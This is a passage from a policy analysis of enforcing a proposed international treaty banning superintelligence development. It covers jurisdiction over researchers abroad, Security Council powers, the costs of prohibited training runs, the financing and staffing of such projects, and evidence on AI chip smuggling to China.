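Export controls attach conditions to the technology itself. The United States claims authority over many foreign-made products that depend on American technology, including chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Under MIRI's draft, applications to sell AI chips or the equipment to make them to a non-party state would face a presumption of denial, meaning officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Export controls can also apply within the exporting country. American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export even if both people are in California. Persuasion's June 2026 essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* describes how the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, which forced the company to disable both.

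That episode shows how quickly a government can act against a company on its own territory. It has far less power over hardware that has already left the country. A licence may forbid the buyer to train large models, but a host state outside the treaty has no duty to check, and the exporter's main remedy is to refuse spare parts and future orders. Controls are weakest for published methods and open-weight models.

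A state can also claim authority over foreign conduct that causes harm at home. Competition law relies on this principle, and the European Union applies its AI Act to foreign companies that put their systems on the EU market. The threat of exclusion from a market works on firms that want customers there, but it may not change what they do elsewhere. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, after governments objected to sexualised deepfakes from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, the company blocked them only in countries where they were illegal. A secret laboratory with no product has no customers to lose, and any court would act too late to prevent the most serious harm.

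Prosecutors could instead use the protective principle, which lets states punish foreigners for acts abroad that threaten their vital interests, such as counterfeiting their currency. Scher and colleagues suggest that parties explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity, so that national courts could claim authority over suspects of any nationality. The International Criminal Court would be less help, because neither the United States nor China is a member and its members would first have to amend its statute. Both ideas would give parties a reason to arrest a founder who travels, but the state hosting her would still have no obligation to hand her over.

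### The clauses against helping banned research

Article VIII of MIRI's draft is meant to stop a project from exploiting gaps between national laws. It bars parties from helping with banned research, encouraging it or passing it on. The article's list of forbidden help covers money, purchases and premises for the work, supervision and teaching, publication of results, the supply of restricted chips or tools, and arranging for researchers to work together. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. Each of these states that is a party would have to stop the part that happens under its authority.

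The clause binds governments, so a citizen would break the law only if her own state had legislated. Article IX requires each party to penalise "domestic researchers and organizations" that conduct restricted research, but neither article includes the Chemical Weapons Convention's requirement to cover nationals abroad. A reluctant government could argue that it had no duty to penalise what its citizens did in other countries. The MIRI team has since proposed legal duties that still apply when people go abroad, and one sentence borrowed from the Convention would add them to the text.

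The draft also treats research and training separately. Article VIII covers prohibited research, such as work on much more efficient training methods. Article IV covers large training runs, which parties may not conduct or permit within their jurisdiction. If our founder paid for an enormous run abroad using only familiar methods, her home state might have no explicit duty to stop her. Negotiators could close this gap too, by applying the list in Article VIII to training. Proving intent would be easier, because the draft presumes that unauthorised AI development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence.

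Governments already restrict funding and equipment under sanctions and export law. Teaching and publishing are harder to ban because they are speech. Scher and colleagues look to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, created it. They admit that the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. The best chance to settle it came in 1979, when the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Until 1996 the United States also controlled encryption software as a defence article. An appeals panel held in 1999 that the successor rules violated free speech, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

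Supporters of the clause have a stronger precedent in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on training and advising foreign terrorist organisations, even for peaceful purposes, and stressed that people remained free to speak independently. By that reasoning, Congress could probably forbid Americans to teach at a named foreign laboratory. It would have much more trouble forbidding them to publish a paper that the laboratory could read, even though the paper would help a prohibited project just as much.

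MIRI has narrowed the ban, which makes it easier to defend. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, restricted any new training method that made frontier models more capable or efficient, and all research into forms of AI other than machine learning. The November 2025 text covers only work that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification. An American judge might still find "materially" too vague for a criminal law. If the courts struck the law down, the United States would remain in breach of the treaty, since Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a state from using its national law as an excuse. The United States would therefore probably ask for a formal free-speech exception when it joined.

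Freedom of movement raises a similar problem. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified and China has only signed, protects everyone's right to leave any country, including their own. States may restrict this right by law where national security requires it. Orders against a few hundred people with exceptionally sensitive knowledge might meet that standard, but a travel ban on every AI engineer almost certainly would not. MIRI's earlier version would have let inspectors monitor researchers' employment and whereabouts. The later version mentions only employment and cites the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 kept former Soviet weapons scientists in paid civilian work. Monitoring employment would show that someone had left a job in AI but would not stop them from leaving the country.

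### A duty for every state through the Security Council

The UN Security Council can impose duties on states that have not joined a treaty, because all UN members have agreed in the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. Under Chapter VII, it can make binding decisions when it finds a threat to international peace. It used this power against private actors in *Resolution 1540*, adopted in April 2004, soon after the exposure of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network.

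The resolution bars every state from supporting non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that forbid such actors from making, acquiring or using them. States must also control the relevant materials and, as the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will notes, report their progress to a committee of the Council. The London think tank Chatham House explains that the Council could impose these rules because it had found the spread of such weapons to be a threat to international peace. If it made the same finding about superintelligence, it could order a state outside the AI treaty to outlaw our founder's laboratory.

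A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. MIRI's draft starts with China and the United States as parties, so they could propose an AI version of Resolution 1540 knowing that neither would veto it. A small state that refused to join the treaty would then need Britain, France or Russia to protect it. But a permanent member that stayed out of the treaty could veto any duty aimed at its own companies or those of a friendly state.

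An American veto is currently the most obvious obstacle. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* reports that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned the Council about the risks of AI, and that in the same chamber the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control. It also reports that twenty countries and the European Union have called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body. China, India and the United States did not sign. The United Arab Emirates did, which is mildly encouraging because it is one of the few possible holdouts with enough chips to be useful to our founder.

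The Security Council may find it as hard to agree that AI threatens peace as to avoid a veto. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, an interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, Goldberg describes a sharp difference between how richer and poorer countries see the risks. Even Resolution 1540 met resistance because some governments disliked the idea of fifteen states legislating for everyone else, and the Council held an open debate six days before the vote. That resolution built on existing treaties against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, while an AI resolution would have one new and incomplete treaty behind it.

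An AI resolution would also need a different definition of a non-state actor. Resolution 1540 defines one as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. A host state that wanted to protect our founder could give her a licence and argue that the definition no longer covered her. An AI resolution would therefore have to cover licensed companies too, and governments with AI industries would resist that more strongly than a rule about terrorists.

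### Ships, the seabed and orbit

A data centre on a ship on the high seas would generally be under the exclusive jurisdiction of the state whose flag the ship flies, and several states register foreign-owned vessels for a fee. Using a ship under a non-party flag would therefore be similar to using a laboratory in a non-party state, though the ship would have less electricity and worse network connections. Other states' navies may not normally board a ship without the flag state's consent. The law of the sea makes exceptions for piracy, the slave trade, ships without nationality and unauthorised broadcasting, the last of which governments added because of offshore pirate radio. Parties could agree to a similar exception for prohibited AI, but it would apply only to ships flying the parties' own flags.

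A coastal state has authority over platforms up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, and sometimes further out on its continental shelf. Beyond that, no state owns the seabed, and the International Seabed Authority regulates mining there, not computing. Jurisdiction there would depend mostly on the operator's nationality and where any vessel involved is registered.

Clear rules at sea also depend on strong states being willing to obey them. Browne (2026), in *China's maritime playbook for AI*, recalls that an international tribunal ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea a decade ago, and that China dismissed the ruling as a scrap of paper. A private ship flying a small state's flag would have less protection, unless a major power chose to defend it.

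Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which the appropriate state must authorise and continually supervise. No equally general rule makes a state responsible for a private laboratory on its land. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it. But the Outer Space Treaty doesn't forbid AI training, so a state that has not joined the AI treaty could lawfully authorise and supervise an orbital data centre.

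### One laboratory, five nationalities

Suppose the United States, China and the Netherlands have joined the treaty and made it a crime for their citizens to fund or work on a prohibited project anywhere. Brazil has not joined. Our founder, an American, pays for a laboratory in another state that has not joined, and that state has licensed the laboratory. She employs an American, a Chinese, a Dutch and a Brazilian engineer, and a citizen of the host state.

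The founder commits an offence when she sends the money. American prosecutors can indict her and ask a court to freeze her shares, and renouncing her citizenship afterwards would not lift the indictment. The wording of the statute matters because American courts assume that a law applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. Prosecutors probably cannot reach money that she moved to a bank in the host state before the treaty took effect.

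The American engineer is in the same position but has fewer assets to lose. The Chinese engineer could take the host's citizenship, and would then automatically lose his Chinese nationality because China does not recognise dual nationality. If he came back, China could still prosecute him for what he did while he was a Chinese national. The Dutch engineer risks arrest at home and in any other country willing to extradite her. All three can keep working as long as they stay where they are and the host protects them.

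The Brazilian has broken no law of his own country, and Brazil's constitution forbids the extradition of native-born citizens. Party states can refuse him a visa, but they can prosecute him only on some other ground, for example if he took export-controlled technology from a former employer in California. They have even less reach over the host's own citizen. Neither faces much legal risk unless they travel to a party state that relies on the protective principle.

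The parties can also refuse to sell the laboratory more chips or repair the ones it has, whatever the nationality of its staff. The host state has no duty to help them unless the Security Council creates one that covers licensed companies, and the *Lotus* rule bars foreign police from entering the laboratory. The UN Charter governs the separate question of whether a party state could lawfully use force against the laboratory.

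The laboratory therefore stays open, but three of its five engineers cannot safely go home. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to want a lawful career, so our founder would have to offer a great deal to replace one, though someone who believes in the project might not mind the risk. Her employees might also report her. MIRI's draft would give whistleblowers asylum and protection from criminal action in retaliation for what they disclose, but it does not clearly grant immunity to an engineer who has broken the ban himself. Without clear immunity, the three who know they face prosecution at home have a reason to keep quiet.

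## What would a prohibited AI project cost, and who could pay for it?

Our founder can keep her laboratory abroad open only as long as she can pay for it. Computing is the largest expense, and a short calculation gives its cost.

### The price of one training run

In a large training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so a well-run project gets about 40% of an H100's full speed, or 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. That is about 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour (one chip working for an hour). A run of 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI's ban begins, takes roughly 700,000 chip-hours. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, or about 8,000 chips running for a year.

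The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Customers without a long contract usually pay more. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* cites a market median of about $3.39, and IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists $5.97 for capacity reserved with Amazon. At $2.35 to $3.39 an hour, the 10^24 FLOP run costs $1.6 million to $2.4 million, and the 10^26 FLOP run costs about $160 million to $235 million. At Amazon's price, the larger run would cost about $415 million.

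Buying 8,000 chips would cost $280 million at $35,000 each, slightly more than a year's rent at the market median. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the hardware of Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, cost $7 billion for 200,000 chips, which is $35,000 per chip. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) gives $25,000 to $35,000 for a single H100 without a server. Finishing the same run in three months would take 32,000 chips and raise the purchase cost to $1.1 billion, but the rental bill would stay the same because the number of chip-hours does not change.

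An owner also pays for power and buildings, which a tenant's rent already includes. Colossus draws about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so 8,000 chips need 12 megawatts. At $80 per megawatt-hour, a year's electricity costs about $8 million, which is little compared with the cost of the hardware. Data centres typically cost more than $10 million per megawatt to build, which adds at least $120 million unless the project can take over an existing site.

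The assumption of 40% is also generous. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for the main stage of training on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. It assumes only 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, because the chips spend much of the time generating the model's attempts. At those rates, each FLOP of reinforcement learning costs two to eight times as much as in the calculation above. Even so, reaching MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training would cost between $0.3 million and $2 million.

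### What the final run leaves out

Developers don't know in advance which methods will work in a large model. Before the final run, they test ideas at smaller scales, generate training data and abandon disappointing models. Denain and Wu estimated how much of companies' spending on computing for research and development goes to the final runs of released models. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, when the company spent about $5 billion on this computing. At two smaller Chinese companies, it was 12.3% for Z.ai, which spent $216 million, and 22.6% for MiniMax, which spent $141 million.

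If a prohibited project followed the same pattern, its total computing cost would be four to ten times the cost of its final run. The table applies that multiplier to the rental cost of five sizes of run, at the 2026 prices above. The purchase column assumes the final run takes a year.

| Final run | Chip-hours | Chips needed for a year | Rent for the final run | Price of those chips | Rent with experiments and failed runs |
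|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 700,000 | 80 | $1.6–2.4 million | $2.8 million | $7–25 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | 800 | $16–24 million | $28 million | $70–245 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | 8,000 | $160–235 million | $280 million | $0.7–2.5 billion |
| 10^27 FLOP | 700 million | 80,000 | $1.6–2.4 billion | $2.8 billion | $7–25 billion |
| 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 14 billion | 1.6 million | $33–47 billion | $55 billion | $145–490 billion |

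The multiplier is rough because it describes companies that develop several models at once and do research that may never lead to a product. A laboratory with a single goal might spend less. Denain and Wu also expected lagging companies to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what has worked elsewhere, but found that this holds for MiniMax and not for Z.ai. The data cover only three companies, so the table's figures are uncertain. A project that repeated a published method might cost much less than the table shows, and one that tried something new might cost more.

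Data can be a large expense for a lawful company. Anthropic's 2025 costs included a $1.5 billion settlement with authors over its use of their books. A project already breaking a treaty is unlikely to pay for copyright licences, so it might spend less on data.

### Matching the frontier and passing it

Leading developers no longer disclose how much computing they use to train their models. The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest run of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. A project trying to match today's best public models by the same methods would therefore need roughly 10^27 FLOP and $7 billion to $25 billion for computing.

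Actual budgets fall within that range. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and its own internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $12 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* projected that OpenAI's research computing would reach about $9 billion in 2025. The final run may be cheaper than the table suggests. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, counting only energy and the share of the hardware's life that the run used up. Companies that own newer chips pay less per FLOP than someone who rents H100s.

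A follower can save more through distillation. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI guesses that this cuts the computing bill several-fold but doubts that it can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. All these figures are for 2026 and will fall as methods improve.

The cost of passing the frontier depends on which states have joined the treaty. If the United States and China both join and comply, the frontier stops advancing, and an outsider that has matched it can pass it just by continuing. If either stays out, the frontier keeps advancing. According to Epoch AI, training costs at the frontier have grown 3.5-fold a year and the computing involved fivefold, so the price per FLOP has fallen by about 30% a year. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028. At that rate of price decline, the cost in the last row of the table would by then have fallen by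 about half, to between $70 billion and $240 billion.

Frontier AI companies are preparing to spend sums like these. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from the company's prospectus, though much of the capacity will serve customers. These figures are not estimates of what superintelligence would cost, which nobody knows.

### Fortunes, companies and sovereign funds

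More than 3,000 billionaires together own nearly $20 trillion, according to Associated Press' *The number of billionaires surges past 3,000* (2026). Their average fortune is about $6.5 billion. Less than 0.4% of that could pay for the computing behind a 10^24 run. A project built around a 10^26 run might cost between 10% and 40% of it, and matching the frontier would cost all of it or more.

The very richest have far more. Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026) gives Forbes's estimates of $890 billion for Elon Musk, $377 billion for Jeff Bezos and $150 billion for Larry Ellison in tenth place. All ten have the net worth to match the frontier, and some could fund the smaller projects with a tiny share of their wealth. The upper estimate for a project built around a 10^26 run is close to the $2 billion that Steve Ballmer paid for a basketball team in 2014.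 For most of the ten, passing a frontier that keeps moving could take their entire fortune.

These fortunes are also unstable, because they consist mostly of shares. IBTimes Australia's *10 Richest Men In The World* reports that Bloomberg valued Musk's wealth at $977 billion earlier in the autumn and at $813 billion on 25 November, a difference larger than Ellison's fortune. Several of the ten owe their wealth to companies that build AI or supply its hardware. A treaty that halted frontier development would probably cut the value of those companies' shares before their owners could use them to fund evasion.

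A company can pay for development out of income. Based on the revenue and losses reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, Anthropic's operating costs from 2023 to June 2026 were about $34 billion, of which customers covered about $21 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company still holds $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. A secret laboratory would save the cost of serving customers but would have no income from them, so its owner would have to pay for everything. An established company with another source of profit is in a better position. Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, had about $85 billion left in 2024 after its operating costs and investments, enough to match frontier spending several times over.

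Sovereign wealth funds are larger than almost any private fortune. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund had more than $900 billion in assets at the end of 2024, and Norway's oil fund has about $2 trillion. Because governments own these funds, they matter here as backers of firms that are private only in name. A Gulf fund could pay for everything in the table except perhaps the last row. Norway's fund publishes all its investments, so it could not finance a project secretly.

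### How much can be spent unseen

Selling listed shares is the most visible way to raise money. Directors, senior executives and owners of more than 10% of a listed American company must report their trades within two business days. When Musk bought Twitter in 2022, anyone could follow his sales of about $23 billion of Tesla shares in public filings. Borrowing against shares avoids a sale, but the bank will ask what the loan is for, and listed companies must disclose which shares their executives have pledged.

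Cash, property and stakes in unlisted companies attract less attention. Wealthy families often manage these through a family office, a private firm that has no outside shareholders and usually publishes no accounts. Archegos, the family office of the investor Bill Hwang, built up positions worth more than $100 billion by early 2021 through contracts with several banks. Each bank knew only its own share until the firm collapsed and left them with losses of over $10 billion. Financial supervisors have tightened their scrutiny since then, but a project could still divide its payments in a similar way.

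Nobody has published an estimate of how much of a fortune its owner could spend unnoticed. Suppose our founder is worth $6.5 billion and has a tenth of it in cash or in assets she can sell privately. That $650 million would comfortably cover a 10^25 project and nearly cover the cheapest version of a 10^26 one. To match the frontier, she would need at least ten times as much and would have to sell her company's shares publicly. Even if she spent only the $650 million, her bankers and tax advisers would see large payments leave, though they might not know what she was buying.

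Companies can keep their spending out of public view for a long time. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed what they spend on research computing only when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Larger spending is harder to hide because too many other firms are involved. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, notes that a filing by SpaceX, xAI's owner, revealed Anthropic's contract to rent computing power from xAI, reportedly worth $1.25 billion a month, while Anthropic's own filing was still confidential. Borrowing on a large scale also brings in lenders, who want to know where the chips are and who will pay for them. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, lenders have put $35 billion into a company that exists to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom has announced a further deal worth $63 billion.

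Financial monitoring works least well against a company that already has the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. One per cent of that capacity could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in under six months. The company would not have to buy anything, and an auditor would see only its usual electricity and rent bills, so inspectors would have to examine what the chips were doing.

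A project in a tolerant non-party state can spend openly once the money has arrived. The founder then needs financial secrecy mainly while she is moving her wealth out of reach of courts at home. A transfer of several billion dollars shortly before a treaty takes effect would be an obvious thing for her government to look for.

### The people

The supply of skilled staff also limits a secret project. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Many of them work in sales, customer support or business operations, which a secret laboratory would not need. If David Luan is right that fewer than 150 people could lead a frontier project, few of the remaining employees could do so.

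According to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in one quarter of 2026, or about $322,000 per person, nearly two-thirds of it in stock. The non-stock portion comes to roughly $460,000 per person a year. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

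A rival has to offer researchers more than a matching salary. In June 2026 Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth about $98 billion, and almost half of that was in options that holders could not yet exercise. Someone who resigns normally loses those options, which average about $9 million per employee, and senior researchers presumably have far more at stake. A treaty would make it easier for our founder to recruit. If frontier work became illegal, the shares would lose value and some of the people who did the work would lose their jobs, just as she started hiring. MIRI's proposal to pay former developers for safer research would have to be ready by then.

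If she hired 150 experienced people at $5 million a year each, more than ten times Anthropic's average cash pay, she would spend $750 million a year on salaries. That is modest for a project that spends $7 billion or more on computing, but it is about thirty times the upper estimate of the computing cost of crossing MIRI's threshold. A project with that lower aim would hire fewer people and pay them less.

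AI agents might replace some of the staff. In September 2026 Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, and the daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level, according to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The company also uses Claude to run experiments, prepare training data and test models, while its engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing. A few dozen people with such tools could plausibly do what took several hundred in 2024. But Anthropic's headcount has grown more than fivefold over the same period, so the best-documented case is of a company using agents to do more work with more people, and it doesn't show how small a team could be.

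Agents also cost money. Since April 2026, Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices it charges customers, has exceeded its cash spending on staff each month. A prohibited project would have to rent agents from a company that the treaty regulates, or run an open-weight model on its own chips, and those chips would then be unavailable for training. Agents are least likely to supply the unpublished experience of people who have kept a very large training run going and know why earlier ones failed. If models learn to do that work from public information, the shortage of people will no longer be much of an obstacle, and with a smaller staff, fewer people could reveal the project.

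### Who could reach each target

Almost any wealthy private actor could afford to break a treaty that used MIRI's threshold. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, has already trained a model of that size. Its OLMo 2 32B has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. All four types of private actor could therefore afford such a project, including criminal and ideological groups. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had scientists and around $1 billion in assets. A group with those resources could pay for several projects of this size today. But its models would be weaker than those already on sale, unless it had better methods than earlier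 developers.

A ban at 10^25 FLOP, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, would raise the price of a prohibited project to roughly $70 million to $245 million, which is too much for most criminal groups. Billionaires and ordinary large companies could still afford it. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists Saudi Aramco among the developers, so a firm can reach this level without being an AI company.

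Under Miotti's or Aguirre's proposal, the ban begins at about the level of today's frontier, so breaking it costs as much as matching the leading developers. Only established AI companies, other very large firms, state-backed projects, and a small number of individuals could afford this. Our founder could afford it only if she is much richer than the average billionaire and willing to sell shares in public. Individuals would also find it harder to assemble a team than AI companies, which already employ one.

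A project would need tens or hundreds of billions of dollars over several years to pass a frontier that others are still advancing. Musk could in principle pay for it himself, and Bezos could at the lower estimates, though either would have to sell much of what he owns. Otherwise, only the largest technology companies and firms backed by a rich state have that much, and the technology companies would have to raise part of it from lenders and shareholders. If the treaty has stopped the frontier from advancing, more actors could pay for a project, because anyone who can afford to match the frontier may also be able to afford the next step.

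## Could a private actor get the chips or rent the computing power?

A prohibited project with a billion dollars still needs someone to sell it chips or rent it time on them. No treaty has yet tried to keep AI chips from private buyers, so the best evidence comes from American export controls on China. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. The controls work much like a partial agreement, because most of the countries important to chipmaking cooperate, while China is outside the arrangement, wants the chips and has no reason to help enforce the rules. Many of the buyers have been private companies.

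### How many chips reached China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the export controls. It knows how many exports it has licensed, but nobody knows exactly how many chips have been smuggled. The fullest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

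Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so the study estimates the total from both ends. For the supply end, the researchers added up allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out shipments known to have failed, and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then lowered this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

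They estimated the buyers' end by multiplying the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell. They assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. They then added chips that companies import without a dealer, which they put at a little under a fifth of the total. Because these inputs are uncertain, a computer drew values for each many times and recorded the spread of the results. The supply end gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the buyers' end about 700,000. The final estimate combines the two, with more weight on the supply end because court documents often state quantities.

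The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and investigators have found about a quarter of all chip smuggling, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud for the figure of a quarter.

The total for known cases is also less certain than it looks, because two cases account for almost 90% of it. One is the prosecution of people connected with the American server maker Super Micro. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to press reports, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. The other 50,000 may never have gone to China, and Epoch AI's simulation allows for any number from none to all of them. Without these two cases, the documented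 total is about 30,000 H100-equivalents, which would still be enough to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in under four months.

Trade statistics provide a separate check. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with smuggling on the scale the study describes.

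Earlier estimates were lower. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended that work to 2025. The table gives Epoch AI's comparison in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets. The medians for the two years do not add up exactly to the combined figures because the distributions are skewed.

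| Period | Earlier estimates | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based the buyers' side of its study on CNAS's method. All of them rely on mostly the same press reports. Epoch AI's figures are higher partly because it thinks smugglers moved newer chips. It estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their computing power tripled.

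Our founder would need about 8,000 H100s to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a year, which is just over 1% of Epoch AI's middle estimate. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which would raise her hardware bill from $280 million to between $420 million and $560 million. The higher price alone would probably not stop someone who could afford the rest of the project.

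### What the prosecutions revealed

The first American conviction for smuggling AI chips came three years after the controls began. Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman from the Houston area, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty over an operation that ran from October 2024 to May 2025 and involved $160 million of Nvidia chips, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The company had almost no assets, but prosecutors traced more than $50 million in payments to it from companies and individuals with ties to China. The authorities seized some of the chips before they left the country. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100-equivalents from this case as having reached China. A project with that many chips could exceed the 10^24 FLOP threshold of MIRI's training ban in about sixteen days.

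The Super Micro case is far larger. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the scheme began around October 2023 and that in March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the company, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers. One of them, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges, the third defendant is a fugitive, and Super Micro is not a defendant. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors say at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At Epoch AI's ratio of price to computing power for this case, that is about 29,000 H100-equivalents in three weeks.

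Well before the indictment became public, BIS had put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian company that bought the servers. But the indictment describes a December 2025 inspection at which a Commerce Department officer saw decoys in place of servers that were already in China. Security cameras had recorded people preparing the decoys. The inspectors suspected the right company and visited the right site, but did not discover that day that the servers were gone.

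Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Taiwan has since indicted nine people over shipments of newer Nvidia chips, and that police in California have arrested the head of a technology company in connection with $300 million of servers. The rise in prosecutions could mean that enforcement has improved or that smuggling has grown, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which.

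BIS has had few people and little money for this work. In 2023 it had one officer abroad to check on exports across Southeast Asia and Australia. CNAS found that its enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms while its duties grew, and that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, more than twice the $55 million budget. CNAS recommended paying whistleblowers a share of the fines, as the American financial regulator does.

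A larger budget would not solve the problem of controlling chips after a sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export controls assume someone can confirm who is using a chip after it is sold, notice when it moves through a third country, and stop restricted customers from using it over a network. The controls provide none of these abilities. An exporter can check its buyer honestly and still lose track of the chips when the buyer resells them in a country where American officials have no power to search. China has no law against selling the chips once they arrive, and a non-party state would have no treaty obligation to pass one.

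Fast enforcement matters more under a treaty than under export controls. The Super Micro scheme ran for more than two years before anyone was charged. Export controls aim to slow a country down over many years, so a late prosecution can still help by deterring other smugglers and stopping future shipments. It helps much less against a prohibited AI project that needs to finish only one training run.

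### How far this evidence applies to a treaty

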